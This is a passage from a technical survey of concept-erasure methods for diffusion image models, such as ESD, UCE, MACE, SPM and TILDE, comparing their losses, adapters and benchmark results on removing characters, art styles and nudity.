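Kumari and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which was to reverse the training. A model learned Grumpy Cat by reducing its error on pictures of Grumpy Cat, so increasing that error should undo the learning. They capped the error and penalized moving the weights too far, but the longer they trained, the more the pictures turned into noise. A model can predict noise wrongly in many ways, and most of them don't produce a picture of anything. Removing R2D2 with this method also changed pictures of BB8, another *Star Wars* robot, more than Concept Ablation did.

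### Which weights to train, and the misspelling test

Kumari and colleagues compared training the text embedding of the target's name, the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, and the whole U-Net. On correctly spelled prompts, all three removed characters about equally well, and training the embedding did slightly less harm to related concepts than training cross-attention.

When only the embedding was trained, a small spelling mistake in the character's name brought the character back, but the cross-attention edit still worked on misspelled names. A misspelled name breaks into different word fragments, which an edit to the embedding of the correct name probably doesn't reach, while the cross-attention matrices process every fragment. Training the whole U-Net was best only for memorized images.

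The method also worked on the styles of four artists (Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski), with generic painting styles as the anchor. It worked on a combination of concepts too. After Kumari and colleagues mapped "kids with guns" to "kids", the original prompt still produced children, but mostly without guns.

Removing an artist's style did not always block paintings requested by title. After the removal of Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced *The Starry Night*. Kumari and colleagues suggest adding each such title as a further target, but someone has to identify the titles first. They had more success training on images of the target instead of the anchor, which approximates the KL divergence in the reverse direction. This removed famous paintings along with the style, but when the target was a character, it did more damage to related concepts.

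### The cost of a fixed set of training images

As a shortcut, Concept Ablation trains on noisy versions of a fixed set of pictures, but the edited model may pass through quite different latents when it generates an image. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by comparing the edited model's update for the target prompt with the original model's update for a safe prompt at each step. With Concept Ablation, the mismatch grew as the run moved further from the path the original model would have taken.

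Zheng and colleagues generate images with the edited model during training and correct it at the latents it reaches. ESD also trains on the edited model's latents, but Zheng and colleagues specify a safe prompt to replace the target prompt, and they train on unrelated prompts to keep the model's output for those unchanged. They consider the edit successful if, at every latent the edited model visits, it takes the same denoising step for the target prompt as the original model would for the safe prompt.

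On prompts likely to produce sexual content, OPSD-Erase cut the share of flagged images from 34.7% to 0.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 10.6% to 1.1% for Z-Image, a newer model that predicts velocities as FLUX does. When the target was a wider range of unsafe content on Z-Image, a version of ESD left fewer flagged images than OPSD-Erase (1.3% against 4.1%) but did much more damage to the model's ability to follow prompts. Z-Image's score on GenEval, a test of how accurately pictures follow prompts, dropped from 61 to 14 after ESD and to 55 after OPSD-Erase.

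### Choosing a good replacement

Kumari and colleagues found their method robust to the choice of anchor. It removed Grumpy Cat just as well when they mapped it to "British Shorthair" or to "Felidae", the cat family. But they tested this on one target, and mainly compared whether Grumpy Cat was removed.

The anchor also affects the rest of the model. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) removed several objects at once with the empty prompt as the shared anchor, and found that garbage trucks and cassette players both gradually turned into the same sort of vague background.

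A more systematic comparison came from Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They used 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and generated 500 images of each concept to see what an edit had damaged. In each group they removed one concept seven times, with a different anchor each time:

| Anchor | Effect |
|---|---|
| A synonym | Least damage to other concepts, but weak removal |
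| A close relative (two tried) | Best preservation among anchors that removed the target |
| The broader category | More damage than a close relative |
| An unrelated concept (two tried) | About as much damage as the empty prompt |
| The empty prompt | About as much damage as an unrelated concept |

The best anchor for "English springer" was another spaniel, and the best for "garbage truck" was "moving van" or "school bus". A small change in what the model draws presumably needs only a small change in its weights.

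Adaptive Guided Erasure, the method they built on this result, searches for the anchor during training:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_a\Big[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The inner search selects the anchor $a$ that makes the bracketed expression largest. The first term is large when the anchor looks different from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has disturbed the anchor, which favours the target's neighbours. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce both terms, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. Under this objective, an edit succeeds if it removes the target and preserves the concept most at risk.

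A closely related concept isn't always an acceptable replacement, even when it protects the model well. The concept closest to a celebrity is another celebrity, and the model would then draw that person under the wrong name. Recent work still mostly uses broad categories. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) replaces celebrities with "person", MacBooks with "laptop" and nudity with "dressed person". *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses a language model to pick the broader category, or a clearly different member of the same category if no broader one fits.

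Removing nudity may not require naming a replacement concept. *TEA* (2026) uses anchor prompts only to mark the safe side of a boundary. Removal still worked when the anchors were the original prompts with the offending word deleted, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". Deletion doesn't always give a safe prompt, though, because a prompt like "a woman taking a bath" still suggests nudity.

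### One target, many wordings

The *Starry Night* failure is partly a problem of wording, like ESD's failure on prompts that describe the target without naming it. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a language model list 15 other expressions for each target and 15 similar concepts to keep. For "dog", the first list includes "puppy" and "guide dog", and the second includes "wolf" and "cat". CRCE counts as successful if the model doesn't draw the target for any expression, including ones not covered in training, and still draws the similar concepts.

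The text encoder places related phrases near each other, but not reliably enough to supply these lists. In CLIP's text embeddings, "dog" is closer to "cat" (a distance of 0.42) than to "guide dog" (0.54), so a method that removed everything within a certain distance of "dog" could remove cats but leave guide dogs.

CRCE extends ESD's loss and doesn't name a visual replacement. With $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ standing for ESD's training target, as before, the loss is

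$$L=L_{\text{ESD}}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'}k_{c'}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(c')-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}k_r\lVert\epsilon_\theta(r)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum gives $M$ alternative expressions $c'$ the same training target as the name itself. The second keeps the predictions for $N$ neighbours $r$ unchanged. The weights $k$ range from 0.2 to 1 and reflect the language model's confidence that each entry belongs on its list.

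Xue and colleagues trained on ten entries from each list and tested on the other five, with a vision-language model as the judge. For everyday objects, the results were:

| Model | Target recognized when named | Target recognized from unseen expressions | Unseen neighbours still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 83.3% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD-x | 3.3% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
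| MACE | 2.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

CRCE preserved the neighbours almost perfectly, but unseen expressions still brought the object back about a quarter of the time. MACE did much better at blocking unseen expressions but damaged the neighbours more. Training on more examples doesn't seem to help. When each CRCE training step used ten expressions and ten neighbours instead of five and three, unseen expressions brought the object back 54.2% of the time.

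The lists can also include poorly chosen phrases. The list for the Joker included "Gotham City antagonist", and the edited model could no longer draw Batman properly. The list for Tom Cruise included "Scientology adherent", which describes many other people.

### Specifying the whole distribution

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, object to anchors in general. Someone has to choose them, and the damage they cause adds up when removal requests arrive one after another. George and colleagues start instead from the set of pictures that the edited model should produce for each prompt. Among all distributions in which the target is sufficiently rare, they want the one closest to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. That problem has an exact solution:

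$$P_\theta(x\mid y)\propto P_{\theta^*}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

Here $y$ is any prompt, $E(x)$ measures how strongly the image $x$ shows the target, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the removal. Suppose that for some prompt the original model draws Pikachu 60% of the time, a squirrel 30% and a duck 10%. If the penalty eliminates Pikachu and doesn't penalize the other two, the edited model should draw a squirrel 75% of the time and a duck 25%, which keeps their three-to-one ratio without anyone having to choose a replacement.

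ESD's starting formula has the same form, with $\log P(c\mid x)$ in the role of $E(x)$. It therefore favours a picture with a 0.001 probability of being a Van Gogh over one with a probability of 0.01, although neither looks like his work. TILDE avoids this by setting the penalty to zero for any image whose CLIP similarity to the target is below a threshold. Removing Pikachu left related characters recognizable in 76% of their images with the threshold, but in only 8% without it.

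To reach this distribution, George and colleagues train a LoRA adapter with a GFlowNet, which teaches a model to produce samples in proportion to a given score. Ordinary reward maximization, which trains the model to produce only the highest-scoring images, removed Pikachu just as well but left unrelated concepts recognizable in only 33% of images, compared with 88% for the GFlowNet.

Their comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also a useful independent test of Concept Ablation. A vision-language model judged the images, and the figures are percentages:

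| Type of target | Target absent: Concept Ablation | Target absent: TILDE | Related concepts kept: Concept Ablation | Related concepts kept: TILDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 61 | 97 | 91 | 72 |
| Characters and celebrities | 97 | 99 | 59 | 64 |
| Art styles | 86 | 88 | 72 | 76 |

On characters and styles, Concept Ablation (2023) comes within a few points of the 2026 method. It falls further behind on objects, where its results vary widely. It removed bananas and golf balls from more than 90% of images, but cats from only 33% and dogs from 23%. The choice of anchor may explain the low figures. "Cat" is a natural anchor for Grumpy Cat, but a broader anchor for "cat" would be something like "animal", and many pictures of animals are pictures of cats.

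George and colleagues also compared each edited model with a reference model, which they fine-tuned on a collection that left out the removed style. TILDE came closest to the reference. The reference is imperfect, though, because it started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data already included many images of Van Gogh's work.

TILDE also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, where Pikachu still appeared in 1% of images and related characters were recognizable in 73%. Training takes three to five hours per concept on an A100 GPU. The method also depends on CLIP recognizing the target, which it may not do for ambiguous concepts or complicated combinations.

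## LoRA and other small adapters that suppress a concept

ESD and Concept Ablation change the model's existing weights, whereas an adapter leaves them unchanged. People first used adapters to add new concepts to image models, such as a face or a drawing style, but an adapter trained with a removal loss can suppress a concept instead.

### What LoRA adds to a weight matrix

The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021. Suppose a layer has a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA freezes $W$, trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

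$$W'=W+\beta BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\beta$ sets the adapter's strength. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ reduces the layer's $k$ input numbers to $r$, and $B$ expands those to $d$ numbers that the layer adds to its output. The adapter can therefore respond to only $r$ features of the input and shift the output in only $r$ directions.

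Some of the key projection matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4's cross-attention layers turn a text vector of 768 numbers into 320 numbers. Such a matrix has $320\times768=245{,}760$ entries. A rank-4 adapter for it has $4\times(320+768)=4{,}352$ entries, less than 2% as many, and a rank-1 adapter has 1,088.

Because the adapter is a separate sum, developers can handle it in several ways:

- **Merging** adds $\beta BA$ to $W$ once and saves the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model runs at its original speed.
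- **Detaching** leaves the product out again, which brings back the original model.
- **Stacking** adds the products of several adapters to the same $W$. If each was trained alone, they may interfere with one another.

A detachable adapter doesn't change the model's weights, so if a developer publishes the two as separate files, anyone can load the weights alone and generate images of the concept. A separate adapter therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a developer who releases the weights needs to merge the adapter into them first.

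### SPM: an adapter of rank one

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, used the smallest possible rank. Their adapter, SPM, changes a layer's output $y$ for an input $x$ to

$$y=Wx+(v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

Both $v_{\text{reg}}$ and $v_{\text{sig}}$ are trainable vectors. The product $v_{\text{reg}}\cdot x$ is a single number, which should be large when the input carries the target concept and close to zero otherwise. It scales $v_{\text{sig}}$, which pushes the output away from the concept in the same direction for every input. This is rank-1 LoRA with $v_{\text{sig}}$ as $B$ and $v_{\text{reg}}$ as $A$. An SPM adds about 0.05% to the model's size. Lyu and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 when removing Mickey Mouse, and the higher ranks brought no clear benefit.

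With $c$ for the target and $a$ for the anchor concept, the erasing loss trains the adapted model's prediction for $c$ to match

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,a,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,a,t)\big]$$

This is ESD's target with an anchor in place of the empty prompt. Lyu and colleagues used the empty prompt as the anchor in their main experiments, so the two targets are identical there. In those experiments, SPM differs from ESD by using an adapter and two protections for other concepts.

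One protection works during training. The anchoring loss, which has nothing to do with anchor concepts, keeps the model's predictions for other text embeddings $c'$ where they were:

$$L_{\text{anc}}=\mathbb{E}_{c'}\Big[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2\Big],\qquad P(c')\propto\big(1-|\cos(c',c)|\big)^{\alpha}$$

The cosine measures how similar an embedding is to the target's, and the exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the sampling favours dissimilar ones. An embedding with a similarity of 0.2 is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.9 when $\alpha=1$, and 64 times as likely when $\alpha=2$. Distant concepts thus get the most protection, while synonyms of the target can change with it.

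The other protection works during generation. The software multiplies the adapter's contribution by a strength $\gamma$, computed for each prompt as the larger of two numbers: the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the target's name, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. The prompt "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so $\gamma$ is 1. If a user describes the style without naming the painter, the adapter runs at a lower strength. Because $\gamma$ depends on the prompt, merging the adapter into the weights would lose this protection.

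Both protections also weaken the removal. The table shows the results when Lyu and colleagues removed Mickey Mouse. The first column of figures gives the share of "Mickey" images that CLIP matched to the replacement rather than to Mickey, which was 2.5% before the edit. The other columns use FID to measure how much images of untargeted concepts differed from the original model's, so lower is better.

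| Version of SPM | Mickey images matched to the replacement | Change in Snoopy images | Change in legislator images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 78.9% | 103.5 | 60.6 |
| Anchoring loss only | 35.1% | 50.3 | 27.3 |
| Prompt-dependent strength only | 41.1% | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 13.5% | 31.3 | 10.7 |

With both protections, CLIP still matched more than 86% of the images to "Mickey". Lyu and colleagues argue that this understates the removal, because in their sample pictures the character is gone and any further change in the score comes from the background. After the removal of Snoopy, CLIP matched only 20.1% of SPM's images to the replacement, compared with 77.6% of ESD's, but SPM changed pictures of Mickey less (by 28.4, compared with 129.1 for ESD). SPM removed nudity more effectively than it removed the characters, cutting detections of exposed body parts by 85.3% on the I2P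 prompts.

An SPM trained on one model also works on related models. Lyu and colleagues trained adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without further training, to version 1.5 and three popular community models. The target is also absent from their sample pictures for these models, presumably because the models have much in common with version 1.4. They estimate that removing 20 concepts from five models takes 24.5 GPU-hours with SPM and 70.25 with ESD, even though SPM takes longer for a single concept on a single model.

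### UCE: editing weights without training

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes UCE, a method that calculates new key and value matrices for cross-attention directly, without training. UCE isn't an adapter, but MACE, the adapter method with the best-known results on long lists of concepts, uses the same calculation twice.

The user supplies a list $E$ of concepts to edit, each with an anchor, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. For each target embedding $c_i$, the desired output $v_i^*$ is what the old matrix gives for the anchor, $W^{\text{old}}a_i$. UCE then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimizes

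$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum is small when the targets produce their anchors' outputs, and the second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same outputs as before. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{T}+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

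The edit takes less than a minute, but a matrix that takes 768 numbers as input can satisfy at most 768 independent requirements exactly. If there are more, the formula spreads the error over all the concepts on both lists.

When UCE removed ten object classes one at a time, a classifier recognized the removed class in 2.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%, and the other classes in 79.8%, slightly above the original 78.2%. With ESD-u, the classifier recognized the removed class in 12.6% of images and the others in only 63.2%. UCE was weaker on nudity, which it reduced by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test.

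Removing too many concepts degrades the model's images in general. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues took 1,000 artists, removed some and put the rest on the list of concepts to preserve. After 100 removals, FID on everyday captions was 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5. After 500, it was 72.4, and images no longer matched their prompts well. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images properly.

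### MACE: one LoRA per concept, then a merger

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, set out to remove 100 concepts at once, in three stages.

The first stage deals with the words around the target. A text encoder mixes information between tokens, so in "a photo of a puppy" the other tokens also carry information about the puppy. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore applies a least-squares edit like UCE's to the surrounding words. For the target "airplane" and the anchor "sky", it gives the words around "airplane" the keys and values they would have if the prompt contained "sky" instead. It leaves the keys and values for "airplane" itself unchanged to avoid disturbing other concepts that share the word.

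The second stage trains a separate LoRA adapter for each target, on the key and value matrices. The original model generates eight images of the target, and a segmentation program marks where the target appears in each. Training then reduces the attention that those regions pay to the target's name:

$$\min\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\big\lVert \mathbf{A}^{i}_{t,l}\odot\mathbf{M}\big\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\mathbf{A}^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map for token $i$ at layer $l$ and step $t$, $S$ is the set of tokens in the target's name, and $\mathbf{M}$ is the mask, which is 1 where the target appears and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the norm term sums the squares of the resulting entries. Fifty updates are enough to train each adapter.

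Most of those updates use steps 200 to 400 out of 1,000, where the picture is already fairly clean. At the noisier steps, the model forms only the outline of a face, which could become anyone's. Training the model at those steps to remove Bill Clinton could also change its images of Bill Murray, because the two prompts share a first name. Lu and colleagues note that focusing on the cleaner steps helps most when many targets share words with concepts the model should keep.

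The third stage combines the adapters. Instead of adding up 100 products, MACE solves another least-squares problem to find one matrix $W^*$:

$$\min_{W^*}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{e\in F_i}\big\lVert W^*e-(W'+B_iA_i)\,e\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{p}\big\lVert W^*p-Wp\big\rVert_2^2$$

$F_i$ contains the embeddings for target $i$, $W'$ is the matrix from the first stage, and $p$ runs over embeddings of ordinary captions. $W^*$ should act on each target's embeddings as that target's own adapter would, and on everything else as the original matrix $W$ did. The final model contains no separate adapters that someone could detach after a developer releases it.

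Lu and colleagues tested each part by removing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checking whether a face recognizer could still identify them and 100 others:

| Version | Removed celebrities identified | Other celebrities identified |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit of surrounding words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With LoRA, adapters averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With LoRA, least-squares fusion | 18.7% | 61.8% |
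| The same, with the focus on steps 200–400 | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging the adapters removed almost everyone, including most of the people the model was supposed to keep. Least-squares fusion restored many of those people but weakened removal. Focusing on certain steps then improved both removal and retention by a wide margin, so it matters at least as much as the fusion rule.

In another test, each method removed ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, one at a time. CLIP then classified pictures of the target, of three synonyms for it ("feline" for "cat", for example) and of the other nine classes. The averages were:

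| Method | Target recognized | Synonyms recognized | Other classes recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.3% | 83.4% | 98.6% |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |

Concept Ablation had almost no effect here, which fits George and colleagues' finding that it often fails on broad classes such as cats and dogs. MACE outperforms UCE by the widest margin on synonyms.

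MACE's lead is smaller on nudity. On the I2P prompts, the detector counted 111 body parts after MACE and 123 after ESD-u, compared with 743 for the unedited model. MACE's pictures of everyday scenes also match their captions slightly less well than ESD-u's, with CLIP scores of 29.4 for MACE, 30.2 for ESD-u and 31.3 for the unedited model.

When MACE removed 100 artists together, the CLIP score for the removed styles fell from 29.6 to 22.6, while the score for other artists barely changed, from 28.9 to 28.6. UCE removed slightly more, but its FID on everyday captions rose to 77.7, compared with the 15.1 that Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues reported for the same number of artists. The difference may be due to the number of artists preserved, which was 900 in their test and only 100 in the one by Lu and colleagues. But MACE's overall score on celebrities fell noticeably when the number removed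 rose from 10 to 100.

### UnGuide: choosing between two models for each prompt

A plain LoRA adapter trained to remove cats can also change pictures of dogs, and its pictures for "cat" may not look like anything natural. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, describe both side effects and deal with them at generation time. They train the adapter with the same kind of target as SPM's, using places as the anchors, such as "forest" for "cat" and "sea" for "automobile". At each generation step, they then run the original model as well as the adapted one and combine the two predictions:

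$$\epsilon=w\,\tilde\epsilon_{\theta^*}+(1-w)\,\tilde\epsilon_{\theta}$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ is the original model's prediction and $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$ is the adapted model's, both after classifier-free guidance. Suppose the original model predicts 1.0 for one number of the latent and the adapted model predicts 0.4. With $w=1$ the result is 1.0, the same as the original prediction. With $w=-1$ it is $-1.0+2\times0.4=-0.2$, which is further from the original prediction than the adapted model's 0.4. With $w=2$ it is 1.6, which differs from the original prediction in the opposite direction.

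The software sets the weight $w$ to one of two values, depending on the prompt. It starts generating several images from the prompt, stops each partway, and measures the difference between the two models' noise predictions. It then does the same with an empty prompt. If the average difference is larger for the user's prompt, that prompt probably contains the target, and the software sets $w$ to $-1$. Otherwise, it sets $w$ to 2 in the object tests and 1 for everyday captions.

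On the ten everyday classes, UnGuide left the target recognizable in 6.5% of images and its synonyms in 7.7%, while CLIP recognized the other classes in 98.7% of their images. All three figures are slightly better than MACE's. For nudity, Polowczyk and colleagues trained the adapter on the layers outside cross-attention, as in ESD-u, and the detector counted only 31 body parts on the I2P prompts.

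These retention figures depend mostly on the switch. When $w=1$, the original model generates the image alone, so the adapter can't degrade it. Yet the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.3 to 29.6, which suggests that the switch misclassified a fair number of harmless captions as containing nudity.

UnGuide needs both models for every picture, plus the trial runs for the switch, which Polowczyk and colleagues consider a minor drawback. A greater drawback for open models is that the unedited weights must be present, so a user can restore the concept just by not applying the adapter. UnGuide can also combine an adapter for an object with one for a style by taking a weighted sum, but Polowczyk and colleagues show only sample pictures of this, and MACE's results from averaging 100 adapters suggest that it wouldn't work for long lists of concepts.

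### SPARE: limiting which weights an adapter can reach

LoRA limits an adapter's rank, but the product $BA$ can still change every entry of $W$. Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, a method also known as FADE, add a mask:

$$h=Wx+\big((BA)\odot M\big)x$$

The mask $M$ is based on the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, computed on images of the target. A large gradient means that a small change in that weight would strongly affect how the model handles those images. $M$ is 1 where the gradient exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, so the adapter can change only the weights that matter most for the target.

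Training uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier outputs. Mola and colleagues switch the adapter off for the original model's prediction and on for the edited one, so they don't need a second copy of the model in memory. For images of the target, the edited prediction for the target's name should match the original prediction for a replacement concept, much as in Concept Ablation. For other images, the prediction should stay the same. Two weights set the balance between removal and retention. After training, developers can merge the 3.1-megabyte adapter into the model, and they can undo the merge.

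Mola and colleagues tested SPARE on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of pictures in which every object appears in every style. This makes it possible to check whether removing a style harms objects, and the reverse. The figures are percentages, and higher is better throughout:

| Method | Target style absent | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Target object absent | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
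| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| SPARE | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 99.8 |

These results, like Lyu and colleagues' own figures, suggest that SPM protects other concepts partly by removing less of the target concept. UCE badly damages other classes here, although it left them intact in its own ten-class test.

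Mola and colleagues obtained SPARE's near-perfect scores with its mask switched off. In a smaller test on ten styles and ten objects, they used the mask to let the adapter change only half of the weights. Removal stayed at 100% for styles and was 95.2% for objects, and retention was between 94.7% and 98.4%. These results are slightly worse than those without the mask, but the adapter was also trained for only a third as many steps, so the mask's effect is unclear.

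The training data probably explains more. SPARE was trained on all the benchmark's pictures of the target and a sample of its pictures of other concepts, whereas ESD needs only a name. Mola and colleagues say that self-distillation is enough to prevent forgetting when a large set of similar pictures is available, and they expect the mask to matter when there is no such set.

They also re-examined which steps to train. In one experiment they changed the prompt partway through generation. Switching from "green apple" to "red apple" after five steps was too late to change the colour, but switching from "fox" to "dog" halfway through a 30-step run still produced a dog. The best steps therefore depend on the target and its replacement, whereas MACE always trains on steps 200 to 400. For seven pairs of styles, they used this test to choose a range and trained for only 50 updates. The removed style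 was still recognizable in 31% of images on average, compared with 37% when training sampled all steps equally, though the chosen range did worse for two of the pairs.

Another way to restrain an adapter is to limit how much it changes the direction of the weights. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, splits each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction and applies the low-rank update only to the direction. Kim, Cha and colleagues found in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) that the more an edit changed these directions, the less of the original layout the new picture kept. They start the adapter from the directions most sensitive to the target concept and replace the empty prompt in ESD's training target with a matched safe picture, such as the same person in the same scene with clothes on.

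### Adapters on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3

The main tests of SPM, MACE, UnGuide and SPARE used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Lyu and colleagues also showed sample pictures made with SPM on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, a larger U-Net model. Neither FLUX nor Stable Diffusion 3 has the separate cross-attention layers that MACE edits.

Some parts of the older methods transfer easily. In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on FLUX.1 [dev], attaching them to the matrices that compute queries and keys for the text tokens. Their erasing loss uses ESD's target, with velocities in place of noise predictions, and adds a term that reduces attention to the erased concept's name, as MACE does, but without segmentation. MACE's fusion rule also works in principle, since it applies to any linear layer.

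MACE's direct edit of surrounding words is harder to transfer to FLUX. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding, so one calculation on that embedding covers a whole generation run. In FLUX, the text vectors change from layer to layer as they mix with the image. Ko and colleagues fused their adapters using embeddings taken before this mixing, which may be one reason their version of MACE performed poorly.

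EraseAnything (2025) is the adapter method that later studies on FLUX most often use for comparison. It trains LoRA adapters by alternating between steps that remove the target concept and steps that preserve other concepts. The removal steps reduce attention to the target, and a contrastive loss moves the target's internal features away from those of its synonyms and towards those of unrelated concepts.

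Ko and colleagues tested EraseAnything on prompts that contain two removed concepts. Older models could hardly attempt this task, but FLUX can draw several named characters in one picture. With two characters, EraseAnything's erasure success rate was only 4.0%, compared with 29.2% for the adapted MACE. With a character and an object, the rates were 2.9% and 20.9%.

Their own method, MOSAIC, reached 55.2% and 34.2% by keeping the adapters separate. At each step it runs the original model and each adapted model, and compares their velocity predictions. The predictions differ mainly in the part of the picture where the target is forming. MOSAIC uses the adapted prediction there and the original one everywhere else. This avoids the interference from adding adapters together, but suppressing two targets takes about 2.5 times as much computation as normal generation.

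*FlowErase-RL* (2026) compares methods on FLUX.1 schnell, a faster version of the model, with one concept removed at a time. The nudity column gives the number of detections on the I2P prompts. The object columns give recognition as a percentage of the original model's, averaged over ten classes.

| Method | Body parts detected | Target objects still recognized | Other objects still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
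| Unedited model | 602 | 100 | 100 |
| ESD | 419 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 201 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| FlowErase-RL | 53 | 0.8 | 98.1 |

EraseAnything did slightly better than ESD on nudity. On objects, ESD harmed the targets and the other objects about equally, while EraseAnything harmed the other objects more than the targets. Both figures for EraseAnything, like those in *MOSAIC*, come from researchers promoting a competing method, who may not have found EraseAnything's best settings. Still, two separate groups found that it removed little, using different versions of FLUX and different kinds of target.

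FlowErase-RL replaces the fixed training target with reinforcement learning. The model draws a group of pictures for each prompt that names the concept being removed. A program scores each picture by how well it fits the same prompt with the concept taken out, and for nudity also by whether a detector finds it safe. Training makes the pictures that scored above the group's average more likely. A second score rewards the model for drawing unrelated prompts as it did before, and training puts more weight on this score once removal is going well. Adding the second score cut the rate at which "gas pump" stayed recognizable from 88.8% of the original rate to zero.

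The method still has trouble with longer lists of concepts. After five objects were removed, the remaining objects were recognizable at 71.3% of the original rate. After ten, the FID on everyday captions had risen from 43.6 to 75.1. By comparison, MACE removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

There is less evidence for Stable Diffusion 3, where George and colleagues tested their LoRA-based method, TILDE, on a single character.

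## Damage to everything that was not targeted

Nearly every edit described so far also changed images it was not meant to change. Retention, how well the edited model still generates everything else, varies greatly between methods and usually gets worse as more concepts are removed.

### Why removal spills over

Concepts in a diffusion model share weights. The same matrices process the words "cat" and "church", and the same layers generate images of both, so training that changes how the model generates one will usually change the other as well.

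A single value matrix $W$ in cross-attention is enough to show the effect. Let $c$ be the target's text embedding, scaled to length one, and suppose an edit adds $uc^{T}$ to $W$. The output for the target then shifts by $u$, as intended. The output for any other embedding $r$ shifts by

$$uc^{T}r=(c\cdot r)\,u$$

If $r$ also has length one, $c\cdot r$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A concept with a similarity of 0.8 to the target gets 80% of the shift, and one with a similarity of 0.1 gets 10%.

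Trained edits follow a similar pattern, though less neatly. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed the style "Abstractionism" and then tested other styles. The closer a style's text embedding was to that of "Abstractionism", the more its keys and values had changed and the less often a classifier recognized the style.

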